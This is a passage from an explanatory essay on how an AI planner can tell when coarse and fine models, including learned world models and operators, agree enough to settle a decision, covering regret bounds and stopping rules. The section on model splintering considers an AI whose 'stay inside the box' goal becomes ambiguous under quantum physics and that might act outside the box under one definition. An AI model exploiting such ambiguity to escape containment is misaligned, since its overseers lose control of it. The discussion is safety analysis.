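The algorithm of Cutler and colleagues moves up a level when it has enough data on the states it has recently visited. It moves down when it has learned something new and is about to try an action that it has not yet learned about in the simulator one level down. In the five-action example, it finds at level 3 that actions 1 and 2 are poor, passes this information down, and looks for a better action at level 2. It needed 60 trials at the top level, compared with 80 for a method that only moved up and 100 without any simulators. In the more complex of two tests with the real car, it needed 35% fewer real-world samples than the method that only moved up.

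Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the data counts with a measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value at a new point from nearby observations and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In one experiment, a wheeled robot learned to drive along a corridor without hitting anything, using one simulator and the real corridor. The procedure was as follows:

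1. The robot starts in the simulator. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally picks one at random.
2. After each step, it adds up its uncertainty about the last five actions it took. If the total is 60 or less, it moves up to the real corridor.
3. Before each action in the corridor, it checks its uncertainty about that action in its current state. If this is 15 or more, it drops back to the simulator.
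4. On dropping back, it continues from a matching state. The program rearranges the simulated obstacles to reproduce the robot's distance readings, after rounding.

The robot's average reward in the corridor reached its maximum sooner than with three other strategies, including learning only in the real world. However, the published curves average just two trials.

Neither threshold compares the actions the two levels recommend. A robot could be confident enough to pass both even if the simulator favours turning left and the corridor favours turning right. The rules detect a lack of data, which is only one possible cause of a decision gap.

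*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) predicts disagreement between simulators directly. The study tests automated driving software in one simulator that takes little compute and another that takes much more, then compares their verdicts, safe or unsafe, on each traffic scenario. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, mostly on scenarios that both rated safe. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so when at least one reported a failure, the other usually did not. A high overall rate of agreement can therefore hide frequent disagreement about failures, the cases that matter most.

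SimFusion uses scenarios run in both simulators to learn where the two are likely to agree. It uses the low-fidelity simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the high-fidelity one otherwise. On average it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing in the high-fidelity simulator alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. It still missed some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

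### Models with no single order

All these methods assume that someone can rank the models. But one model may be more accurate than another in some situations and less accurate in others. If the delivery firm had one model that included rush-hour traffic and another that included snow, the better choice would depend on the time and the weather.

Agrawal and McComb (2024), in *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment*, built a test problem with two good designs, one better than the other. They gave a learning algorithm one accurate model and two faster ones. Each faster model represented only one of the good designs and put it in slightly the wrong place. The two faster models could not be ranked by run time, because both took 32 microseconds, compared with 275 for the accurate model.

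The order of the models still affected the result. When the algorithm used the two low-fidelity models in turn and then switched to the high-fidelity one, the search tended to end near the design that the second low-fidelity model represented. Swapping the first two models led the search to the worse design. A convergence test along such a sequence would partly measure the chosen order of the models.

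Agrawal and McComb's own method, ALPHA, compares the models' recommendations instead of following a fixed order. Each model has its own policy, which recommends a direction in which to change the design. If a coarser model's direction is close enough to the most accurate model's, ALPHA mostly uses the coarser model at that point. Otherwise it mostly uses the most accurate one. The largest angle allowed between the two directions shrinks from 90 degrees to zero during training. This comes close to the commenter's idea of comparing what neighbouring models recommend, and it found high-quality designs on the test problem. However, it took more computing time than either fixed sequence, and someone must still specify which model is the most accurate.

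### From social science to physics

Ordering the commenter's models by the size of the things they describe, from particles to societies, does not order them by error. For some pairs of theories, the difference can be calculated. Newton's formula for kinetic energy differs from Einstein's by a fraction of about ¾ (v/c)², where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. Halving the speed cuts the error to a quarter, as halving the spacing does for a second-order method. An AI can use this formula to determine that Newtonian mechanics is good enough for a van, but speed is a property of the object, not the theory, so changing it does not produce a sequence of finer theories in which to look for convergence.

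Moving to another theory can also change what a goal means. A simple model of gases describes them all alike, by pressure, volume and temperature. A more detailed one distinguishes oxygen from nitrogen. The goal "fill the tank to this pressure" means the same in both, but "fill the diver's tank with gas" does not, because the diver can breathe only some of the gases that the simple model treats alike. AI safety researchers call it model splintering when a concept from one model splits into several in the next and a goal that depended on it becomes ambiguous.

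Splintering can produce a decision gap even when both models have their facts right. Suppose the route planner adds a fourth level that includes the hospital grounds. The van still reaches the hospital gate in 42 minutes by the ring road and 45 by the bridge. But the loading dock is next to the bridge entrance, so the van reaches the dock in 47 minutes by the bridge and 51 by the ring road. The better route therefore depends on whether "get to the hospital" means the gate or the dock. More traffic data would not settle that, so the planner needs to ask the firm which it means. This is a different kind of question from the gaps in understanding that the commenter had in mind.

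The essay that prompted the comment has a stranger example. An AI has the goal of staying inside a box, and its designers have defined "inside" in terms of classical physics, where every object has a definite position. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, in which a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. The theory gives only the probability of finding it in each place, and there may be a small probability of finding it beyond the walls. "Inside the box" could now mean at least two things:

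- The probability of finding the AI inside must stay above some threshold, such as 99.999%.
- The probability of finding the AI inside must be as high as possible.

The threshold leaves the AI free to do its work, but maximizing the probability of being inside the box does not. As one reader pointed out, an AI that cared only about maximizing this probability would move to the middle of the box and cool down. Both versions use the same physics and seem to match the original goal, yet they lead to different actions. The reader also warned that any translation from quantum to classical terms leaves some room for dispute about what counts as inside, so an AI might find a way to act outside the box under one definition while staying inside it under another.

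The same reader thought the problem was mostly theoretical, and for an object as large as a computer the quantum probabilities would hardly ever matter. The essay suggested that the AI keep using the classical model to judge its location, much as a physicist who learns that location is ill-defined still does not jump out of a window. That would keep the goal stable, but the AI would then have no independent way to judge from the quantum model whether it was in the box.

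### Matching goals and actions

Two recommendations are comparable only if both models evaluate the same goal and choose from the same actions. SimFusion meets this condition because both simulators run the same scenarios and apply the same test for failure. Models from different sciences would first need a translation between their terms. One way to keep a goal fixed is to define it by something the AI can observe whichever model it uses. The firm could count a delivery as complete when someone at the loading dock scans the package, and every model would then have to predict when that scan happens.

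The actions need matching as well. A detailed model may divide "take the bridge" into several actions, such as using the left lane or the right. If it recommends the left lane, it agrees with a coarser model that recommends the bridge, so the planner should compare the best version of each route. If the detailed model also includes a ferry and recommends it, the coarser model does not contradict that recommendation, because the ferry was not among its options. To test whether the two models disagree about the roads, the planner can run the detailed model with only the bridge and the ring road as options. The coarser model cannot check the separate decision of whether to take the ferry.

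## When the models are learned from data

In the earlier examples, a person wrote the equation or built the simulator at each level. Many AI systems instead learn their models from recorded data. When an engineer runs an ordinary simulation with smaller steps, its results approach the exact solution of its equations. A learned model run with smaller steps may get no closer to the truth, because training fits it to data at a particular spacing, and the fit can include a hidden correction for the error introduced by that step size.

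### How a model absorbs the error of its step

Suppose a computer has to learn the equation y' = −10y from exact values spaced 0.1 apart. Each value is 0.3679 times the one before. The computer assumes that y' = wy and chooses w so that one explicit Euler step of 0.1 reproduces the data:

1 + 0.1w = 0.3679, so w = −6.32

The true rate is −10. An Euler step of 0.1 is very inaccurate for this equation, and the error in the learned rate exactly offsets that inaccuracy. Shorter steps require less correction, but the learned rate stays the same.

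| Step | Euler with the true rate | Euler with the learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3679 |
| 0.05 | 0.2500 | 0.4678 |
| 0.025 | 0.3164 | 0.5026 |
| 0.0125 | 0.3436 | 0.5176 |

Both columns estimate y at time 0.1, where the exact value is 0.3679. The learned model's first result is exact, but each refinement makes it less accurate. Yet an engineer who saw only its last three results in a grid refinement study would have no reason to doubt them. They converge monotonically with an observed order of 1.21, and the error band around the finest result runs from 0.503 to 0.532. That band contains 0.5315, the exact solution of the wrong equation, and is far from the true value.

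### A convergence test that uses data

Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, designed a test that catches this fault by comparing the refined predictions with observations:

1. Train the model on data with spacing Δt, using a numerical method such as explicit Euler to step forward.
2. Use the same step to predict a sequence of data that the model has not seen, and measure the average error.
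3. Repeat the prediction with many longer and shorter steps, adjusting each so that some predictions fall at the same times as the data.
4. Pass the model if its error at every step shorter than Δt is at most slightly larger than its error at Δt.

The error of a good learned model levels off above zero as the step shrinks, because noise and imperfect training leave some error that refinement can't remove. In step 4 of the test, the user has to decide how large an increase to allow. This choice mattered little in the experiments because the models that failed had errors orders of magnitude larger at short steps. The test is partly validation because it uses observations.

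The first experiment used a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The data points were 0.1 apart. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained two neural networks, which are formulas with adjustable numbers fitted to data. Each had just four such numbers, enough to represent the oscillator's equations exactly. One network used explicit Euler, and the other used the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4), which samples the rate of change four times per step and has an error proportional to the fourth power of the step size.

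The Euler network had a very low error at a step of 0.1, but the error rose sharply at steps even slightly longer or shorter. At a step of 0.01, its predictions left the correct path. The RK4 network's error fell as the step shrank and then levelled off, and its predictions at 0.01 stayed close to the correct path.

To fit this data perfectly, an Euler network must learn friction that the oscillator doesn't have. With steps of 0.1, Euler's method makes the swings of a frictionless oscillator grow by about 5% per unit of time, and the learned friction has to cancel that growth. With steps of 0.01, the method adds only 0.5%, but the learned friction stays the same, so the predicted swings lose about a quarter of their size in every cycle.

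Krishnapriyan and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more systems:

- a pendulum with large swings
- populations of predators and prey
- a pendulum described by horizontal and vertical position, which simple methods can solve only with very short steps
- a fluid with two currents rotating in opposite directions

In all four, the Euler network failed and the RK4 network passed. But a higher-order method only postpones the problem. These are the results for the oscillator when the training data were further apart or closer together:

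| Training step | Euler (order 1) | Midpoint (order 2) | RK4 (order 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The pattern agrees with the paper's theory for simple linear equations, in which the error a model absorbs is at most proportional to Δt^p, where p is the order of the method used in training. The problem also occurs outside neural networks. SINDy, which builds a short equation from a list of candidate terms, failed the convergence test when it estimated rates of change with a first-order formula and passed with a fourth-order one.

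Krishnapriyan and colleagues say that a model that passes has learned some continuous dynamics, though perhaps not the true one. As an extreme example, a model that predicts that nothing ever moves would pass, because its error is the same at every step size. A pass is therefore worth little unless the error at the step size used in training is also small. The experiments left out chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly.

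### Finding the cause of a failure

When a learned model predicts poorly at a new time step, either the numerical method or the learned equations could be at fault. *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (Laird and Clark, 2026) separates the two for a model that predicts video of a weight on a spring. Laird and Clark trained the model on frames 0.4 time units apart. At longer steps, its predictions drifted out of time with the real motion. They then split each step of 1.5 into four substeps of 0.375 without changing the learned equations, and the drift almost disappeared. They concluded that the numerical method had caused the drift.

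The good result at a step of 0.375 is weaker evidence than it looks, because that step is close to the training step, and a model that had learned the training step's error would also do well there. The model's accurate predictions at steps of 0.1 and 0.2 count against that explanation. However, Laird and Clark point out that good results at finer steps do not show whether a model has learned the physics or memorized a smooth curve.

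When an AI checks its decisions by refinement, this kind of failure can produce a decision gap that is not caused by missing facts. Suppose the route planner learned its traffic model from hourly counts. It recommends the bridge when it runs the model in hourly steps, but the ring road when it uses five-minute steps. The recommendations may differ only because the model does not work in five-minute steps. Until someone collects five-minute traffic counts, the planner has more reason to trust the hourly result.

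### Grids finer than the training data

The same problem arises with spatial resolution. A machine-learned operator is a model that predicts one whole field, such as water pressure, from another, such as the permeability of rock at every point. Some operators accept grids of any resolution, so researchers hoped for zero-shot super-resolution, in which an operator trained on coarse grids gives accurate answers on fine ones without further training. Coarse grids are useful for training because they require less computation.

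In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested this on three standard problems: flow through a porous material, a simplified one-dimensional fluid equation and turbulent flow. They mainly used the Fourier neural operator, which represents fields as sums of waves. For the porous material, they trained one operator at each of four resolutions and tested each operator at all four. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs.

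| Trained at | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every operator had its lowest error at the resolution it was trained on. The error of the operator trained at 16 nearly doubled with each refinement, whereas the error of a first-order numerical method would have halved. The operator trained on the finest grid, 128, also did worse on coarser grids, with an error nearly seven times larger at 16 than at 128.

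Sakarvadia and colleagues attribute the failures to a form of aliasing, in which rapid variation looks slow because the samples are too far apart. Suppose someone counts the cars on the bridge every 25 hours, at 8 a.m. on Monday, 9 a.m. on Tuesday and so on. Traffic rises and falls every day, but because each count comes an hour later in the day, the counts rise and fall over 25 days. Samples taken at a rate r can represent only frequencies up to r/2, and anything faster appears as a lower frequency.

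A grid with 16 points across can represent at most 8 full waves, so an operator trained on it gets no data on how shorter waves behave. On a finer grid, where shorter waves are possible, it has to extrapolate, and the predictions at 128 points across contained stripes that were not in the correct solution.

Sakarvadia and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of grid spacing and wavelength. In the first, they removed all the short waves from the data and changed only the grid, but the operators still added short waves to their predictions. In the second, they kept the grid fixed and changed which wavelengths the data contained, and the errors again grew at short wavelengths. The operators could not adapt reliably to either change.

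Two proposed remedies also failed. One adds a penalty during training for breaking the physical equation, but the operators performed worse as the penalty's weight increased. The other restricts the operator to the wavelengths in its training data, which prevents false short waves but also leaves out real ones. This restriction worked well for turbulent flow, however, where most of the energy was in long waves.

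The remedy that worked on all three problems was multi-resolution training, which means including data from every resolution at which the operator will be used. Training on two resolutions improved results at those two but not consistently at the others. Training on all four gave good results at all four, even when most of the data were coarse. Compared with training only on the finest grid, a mostly coarse mixture reduced the training data for turbulent flow by 96% and the training time from 21.9 hours to 9.6. (The printed proportions of the mixture add up to 1.9, but 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, from coarsest to finest, would match this reduction in data.)

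Training a learned operator on data at several resolutions makes it more useful, but unlike a refinement study, it does not allow extrapolation to finer grids. It gives evidence about the resolutions in the training data but little about any beyond them.

### When a coarse grid is enough

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no training method can guarantee success on finer grids without further assumptions. Their proof uses a problem in which the output at each grid point is the same number multiplied by +1 or −1, with signs that are chosen at random but stay the same for every input. A single example is enough to learn the signs on the training grid and predict perfectly there, but the training data contain no information about the signs between those points. On a grid m times finer, the expected squared error of any model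 is at least a fixed positive number times (1 − 1/m), however many examples it trains on.

A Fourier neural operator trained on this problem with 128 grid points had a relative error of 0.7% at 128 points, 96% at 256 and 123% at 512. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100%.

Generalization becomes possible when the outputs are smooth enough. Subedi and Tewari assume that values at two points a distance s apart differ by at most c × s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. This is called Hölder continuity, and α = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. If both the true outputs and the model's predictions satisfy it, then on evenly spaced grids

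error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + 8c²d^α / N^(2α)

Here the errors are mean squared errors, N is the number of training points in each direction and d is the number of dimensions. The last term depends on the training grid, and running the trained model on a finer grid does not change it. With α = 1, doubling the number of training points in each direction cuts this term to a quarter.

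Under standard conditions, the solutions for flow through a porous material are smooth enough for this bound to apply, at least away from the edges. The growing errors that Sakarvadia and colleagues found are consistent with the bound, because it is only an upper limit and can be large when the training grid has 16 points. Shock waves violate the smoothness assumption. In a fluid problem with shocks, Subedi and Tewari's operator had an error of 5.8% on its training grid and 20.5% on a grid four times finer.

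Subedi and Tewari distinguish this kind of accuracy from discretization invariance, the property that a model's output converges as its input grid gets finer. A model can have this property and still be wrong at every output point that was not in its training data.

### Planning with learned world models

World models used for planning are also sensitive to the time step. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, trained world models, each at one fixed interval between observations, to control a simulated robot arm. Those trained at intervals of 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded, whatever interval they were tested at. A model trained on a mixture of intervals from 1 to 50 milliseconds, with the interval as an extra input, did better than all the fixed-interval models. Each result comes from only 30 trials. The interval also determines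 how often the arm can change its action, so the comparison does not isolate the accuracy of the predictions.

Other world models skip over many steps. *Escaping the One-Step Trap* (Luo and Li, 2026) studies models that predict the result of a whole skill, such as reaching the next doorway. Such a model can predict every average correctly and still give an action the wrong value. Suppose a skill has an equal chance of reaching a doorway worth 1 after 4 steps or giving up with nothing after 64, and rewards lose 1% of their value per step. The skill is worth 0.48. A model that multiplies the average discount by the average value gets 0.37, because it ignores that the valuable outcome is also the quick one. A step-by-step model would get this right, so planning with the two models could lead to different choices of skill. The coarse model needs to predict the discount separately for each outcome.

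Luo and Li also train their models to make one long jump agree with two jumps of half the length. In some versions, this made predicted rewards far too large. The second short jump started from a predicted state unlike any in the real data, where the model slightly overestimated rewards. The long jump learned the sum of both estimates and was then used to train a jump twice as long, so the error grew with each doubling until predicted rewards reached 485 million. Training the reward estimates on predicted states as well prevented this in all 27 runs. But agreement between levels is much weaker evidence that either level is right when the models are trained to agree.

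Accurate predictions do not guarantee good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a simulated navigation task. When the goals were distant and the larger of two limits on the number of steps applied, the version with the largest one-step prediction error succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts, and the most accurate version succeeded in 26%. The versions also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain, but one-step accuracy was a poor guide to which version planned best.

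*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) removes prediction error by letting the planner use the real simulator as its model. The planner looked five steps ahead and still failed when the target was further away than that. If an AI always looks five steps ahead, refining the steps from one second to a tenth of a second means it looks only half a second ahead instead of five seconds. The finer model may then lead to a worse action because the goal is further away than half a second. For a fair comparison, the AI has to look equally far ahead with both models, which here means ten times as many steps with the finer one. Longer steps can also be good enough for the decision. For example, *FlexiWorld* (2026) trains one model across several time scales, and planning in longer blocks of actions took less time with a similar average success rate.

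## When a stable estimate means a stable decision

A refinement study estimates how much a number might still change. To act on that number, an AI also has to determine how large a change would alter its choice and how much worse a wrong choice would be. Both depend on the margin, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best.

### Why choices jump

Choosing the best action is a discontinuous operation, so an arbitrarily small change in the estimated values can switch the choice if two actions are close enough to a tie. Suppose the route planner predicts 42.00 minutes by the ring road and 42.01 by the bridge, so it chooses the ring road. If a finer model cuts the bridge estimate by 0.02 minutes, just over a second, the planner chooses the bridge instead. The journey times have settled, but there is still a decision gap.

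In this case the gap hardly matters, because the wrong route delays the van by less than a second. That delay is the planner's regret, the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent is more likely to confuse the best action with another when the margin between their values is small, but it also loses less by doing so.

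### The 2e bound

Suppose every estimated value is within e of the true value. The AI takes action a, which has the highest estimate, but the best action is really b. Three facts limit the regret:

1. The true value of b is at most its estimated value plus e.
2. The estimated value of b is at most that of a, or the AI would have taken b.
3. The estimated value of a is at most its true value plus e.

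Together they give

true value of b ≤ true value of a + 2e

so the regret is at most 2e. If the true margin is more than 2e, taking any action but the best would cost more than 2e, so the AI must have taken the best one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, prove both results for AI agents that choose among proposed updates to their own policies.

No smaller multiple of e would work in general. If two actions are really worth 10 and 8.01 and e is 1, the AI might estimate them at 9 and 9.01. It would then take the worse one and lose 1.99.

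The AI knows the estimated margin but not the true one. By facts 1 and 3, the regret is at most 2e minus the estimated lead of a over b, so the choice is also certain to be right if that lead is more than 2e. At level 3 the ring road leads the bridge by three minutes, so the planner can be sure of its choice if both estimates are off by less than a minute and a half.

Over many decisions, the average loss is usually far below 2e. Suppose the planner's true margins are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes and its estimates are within one minute of the truth. It can choose wrongly only when the margin is two minutes or less, which happens in 10% of decisions. A wrong choice loses no more than the margin, which averages one minute in those decisions, so the average regret over all decisions is at most 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. If the estimation errors were half as large, wrong choices would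 be rarer and lose less time, and the limit would fall to a quarter.

### Choices along a continuous scale

The planner might also have to choose a departure time, which can take any value. This choice has no margin, because some departure times are arbitrarily close to the best one. Two models will nearly always recommend slightly different times and so, by a literal definition, have a decision gap.

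The regret can still be small. Suppose leaving x minutes away from the best time costs x² dollars, and the planner considers times up to 15 minutes either side. Its model overvalues later departures by 2 dollars for each minute after the best time and undervalues earlier ones at the same rate. The largest error is 30 dollars, so the 2e bound allows a loss of up to 60 dollars. But the planner leaves only one minute late and loses 1 dollar. If the error grew by 1 dollar per minute instead, the planner would leave half a minute late and lose 25 cents.

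Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) prove a general version in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*. They consider an agent whose estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so 100 times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. If the true value drops at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best action, and the estimation error changes smoothly from one action to the next, the same data can cut the regret to a hundredth. Without that smoothness, the guarantee is only that regret shrinks as fast as the error.

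For continuous choices, an AI should compare the values of the actions the two models recommend. It can evaluate both actions in the finer model and investigate only if one is much better than the other.

### Testing the difference between actions

The 2e bound allows for the worst case, in which one action's value is overestimated by e and the other's is underestimated by e. Often the errors are partly the same, and the shared part cancels when the actions are compared. If the planner ignores rain that slows both routes by 15 minutes, e is 15 minutes, and the bound guarantees the right choice only when the margin exceeds 30 minutes, even though the rain does not affect the choice. An AI should therefore test whether the difference between two actions' values has converged, as well as each value.

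Subtraction can also increase the error. If the two estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one minute each, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study this trade-off in systems that learn to predict rewards, such as the ratings people give to several answers to the same question. Part of each rating may depend on the question alone. One method learns to predict the ratings themselves, and another learns to predict the differences between ratings for the same question.

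When the system chooses from a finite list of possible formulas, learning differences removes the error that the shared part causes. When it fits a linear formula, neither method is always better. Differences still remove the shared error, but they can contain less information about the quantities the system must learn, which makes its estimates more variable.

If a model uses random numbers, the AI can simulate both actions with the same ones, so that the two estimates share more of their error. The planner would simulate the bridge and the ring road with the same breakdowns and weather. If the two results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, this cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision to a tenth. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) applied the method to a simulated programme to prevent mothers from bleeding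 to death after childbirth. Matching the random events between scenarios reduced the number of simulations needed 38-fold in one comparison and 3-fold in another.

### Two leads that start at 1.4

In this constructed example, an AI estimates the value of two actions, in thousands of dollars, at three levels of model fidelity with a refinement ratio of 2.

| Level | Action A | Action B | B's lead |
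|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 8.0 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

B has the higher estimated value at all three levels, so a test that compared only the recommended actions would pass. But B's lead falls by 0.8 and then by 0.4. The change halves with each refinement, so the observed order is 1 and the extrapolated lead is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which means A is better by 200 dollars. Extrapolating the two actions separately gives the same result, with A worth 10.0 and B worth 9.8.

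With the usual safety factor, the error band for the lead is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The band is in units of value because a percentage of the lead becomes meaningless as the lead approaches zero. It is wider than the last lead of 0.2, so the true lead could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7 and the choice is not settled. If the pattern continues, a fourth level would not show the reversal, because both actions are worth 9.75 there and A overtakes B only at the fifth.

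Another pair of actions starts with the same lead but converges differently:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| B's lead, coarse to fine | 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.4, 1.1, 1.025 |
| Observed order | 1 | 2 |
| Extrapolated lead | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Error band | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Range for the true lead | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.99 to 1.06 |

Here the second change, 0.075, is a quarter of the first, 0.3. B's final lead is more than 30 times the error band, so the AI can choose B without refining further.

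Like any Richardson extrapolation, both calculations require levels in the asymptotic range that all approximate the same problem. If the best version of B switched from the left lane to the right lane between levels, the lead could change direction at that point and the formula would no longer fit. The extrapolated lead also doesn't account for any fact missing from all the models.

Three results are too few to test these assumptions, and a small error in one result can make the band too narrow, as in the earlier valve example. Suppose random noise raises the last lead in the first example from 0.2 to 0.3. The observed order rises to 1.4, the extrapolated lead becomes 0.12, and the band becomes 0.075 to 0.525. The AI would conclude that B is certainly better, when A is actually better. An engineer who knew that the method was first order would cap the order at 1, which widens the band to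 include zero. Most of an AI's models have no theoretical order to use as a cap, so the AI would need a fourth level or repeated runs to detect the noise.

### Small errors over a long time

So far each action has had a single estimated value. When an AI makes a long plan, that value depends on many predicted steps, and a small error in each can add up to a large one. The simulation lemma limits the total. It compares two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, in which the AI follows the same policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the models may differ in two ways:

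- ε_R is the largest difference in the expected reward for a step.
- ε_T is the largest L1 distance between their predictions of the next state. To calculate an L1 distance, one takes the difference in probability for each possible next state, ignores the signs and adds them up.

If one model gives a van no chance of breaking down during a step and the other gives it a 0.05% chance, the probabilities of "broken" and "running" each differ by 0.0005, so the L1 distance is 0.001.

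Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original result, which dates from 2002. For any starting state and any policy,

difference in value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, no error in the rewards and a transition error of 0.001, this is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0002 = 4.95. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the two models' values can differ by about 5% of the maximum. At each step, one model can assign up to 0.0005 of the probability to the wrong next states, which changes the value by up to 100 per unit of probability. That comes to about 0.05 per step, and a discount of 0.99 gives future steps the same total weight as 100 undiscounted ones.

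The original bound counts some errors more than once. It assumes that another 0.0005 of the probability can go astray at every step, even after all of it has already done so. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much probability the two models still have in common, and obtain

difference in value ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ (1 − ε_T / 2))

For small errors the two bounds are close, but for large ones the original exceeds the highest possible value and says nothing. These figures are for γ = 0.99 and no error in the rewards:

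| Transition error (L1) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The newer bound is the best possible, because some pairs of models reach it. In one model, a van earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a 0.05% chance per step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The van is worth 100 in the first model and 95.28 in the second.

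Lobel and Parr extend this result to decisions by applying the argument behind the 2e bound to whole policies instead of single actions. If an AI finds the best policy for its model and follows it in the real world, it loses at most twice the difference in value, or about 9.4 out of 100 in this example. A transition error that looks negligible can therefore reverse a choice between two policies whose values differ by several points. As before, shared errors may cancel. If both policies expose the van to the same risk of breaking down, ignoring that risk may have little effect on which policy looks better.

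A similar multiplication occurs when an AI makes a new choice at every step. The 2e bound limits the loss from one choice, assuming the AI acts perfectly afterwards. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn show that a policy's regret is its average loss per choice divided by 1 − γ. If the action values are off by at most 0.1, each choice loses at most 0.2, but with γ = 0.99 the whole policy can lose up to 20.

Because the lemma holds for any two models, an AI can apply it to neighbouring models without knowing which is closer to reality. If their predictions of each step differ by at most 0.001, their values for any policy differ by at most 4.72. For long plans, this bound will often be too loose to settle a choice. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) concludes that better mathematics will not remove the difficulty, because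 the dependence on the length of the plan is real, and that improvements have to come from changing what a simulator learns to predict well.

### When to stop refining

An AI can combine the lead, the error band and the cost of a mistake into a rule for stopping. Let D be the leading action's advantage at the finest level and U the error band around it. The true advantage could be as low as D − U. If D is larger than U, the leader is better throughout the band. If it is smaller, taking the leader now loses at most U − D, and further refinement cannot save more than that. The rule has four cases:

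1. If the leads do not converge steadily, or the observed order is implausible, there is no usable band. The AI refines further or looks for other evidence.
2. If D is greater than U, the AI takes the leading action.
3. If U − D is less than the cost of running the next level, the AI also takes the leading action, because finding out would cost more than being wrong.
4. Otherwise, it runs the next level and starts again.

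With more than two actions, the AI calculates U − D for each rival action and uses the largest value. It should express all quantities, including the loss from delay, in the same unit.

In the first example U − D is 0.3, or 300 dollars, so a further level might be worth running if it costs 20 dollars but not if it costs 400. If the AI has to act at once, taking B loses at most 300 dollars according to the band. Taking A, as the extrapolation suggests, would probably gain 200 dollars compared with B but could lose 700. In the second example D is far above U, so the AI stops immediately.

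The rule is cautious because it compares the cost of refinement with the worst loss instead of the expected loss. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, describe procedures that minimize the cost of gathering evidence plus the expected regret of the final choice. These procedures apply to random sampling error, for which probabilities are easier to justify than for discretization error.

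In their running example, one option is worth exactly zero. The decision-maker initially believes the other's value is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. Each observation costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000. If the decision-maker must choose the number of observations in advance, the best number is 207, and the expected total cost is 418.6, about half from sampling and half from mistakes. If observations cost an eighth as much, the best number rises to 594 and the expected total cost falls to 148.9.

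This procedure allows many mistakes when the stakes are low. If the uncertain option is really worth 2,000, the decision-maker rejects it 39% of the time after 207 observations. The procedure would take enough observations to reduce that rate to 5% only if each one cost less than about a thousandth as much. A fixed confidence level such as 95% would not account for the cost of observations or the size of the loss from a mistake.

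Deciding after each observation whether to continue works better still, taking 119 observations on average and cutting the expected total cost to 194.7. The best rule of this kind requires stronger evidence for stopping early than for stopping late. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a simpler rule that several companies use to compare two versions of a product. They stop the test when the expected regret of the better-looking version falls below a fixed tolerance.

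In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) apply the same reasoning to an agent whose computations have a cost. They prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the exact values would improve a decision by 300 dollars on average and each computation costs 20 dollars, the agent should run no more than 15 on average.

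They also show that an agent should not stop merely because one more computation would not be worthwhile by itself, since it may take several to change the decision. In the first example, the fourth level would make the two actions tie but would not put A ahead, so an AI that looked only one level ahead would see no reason to run it. But if one more computation is worthwhile by itself, the best policy also continues.

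### Refining only what affects the choice

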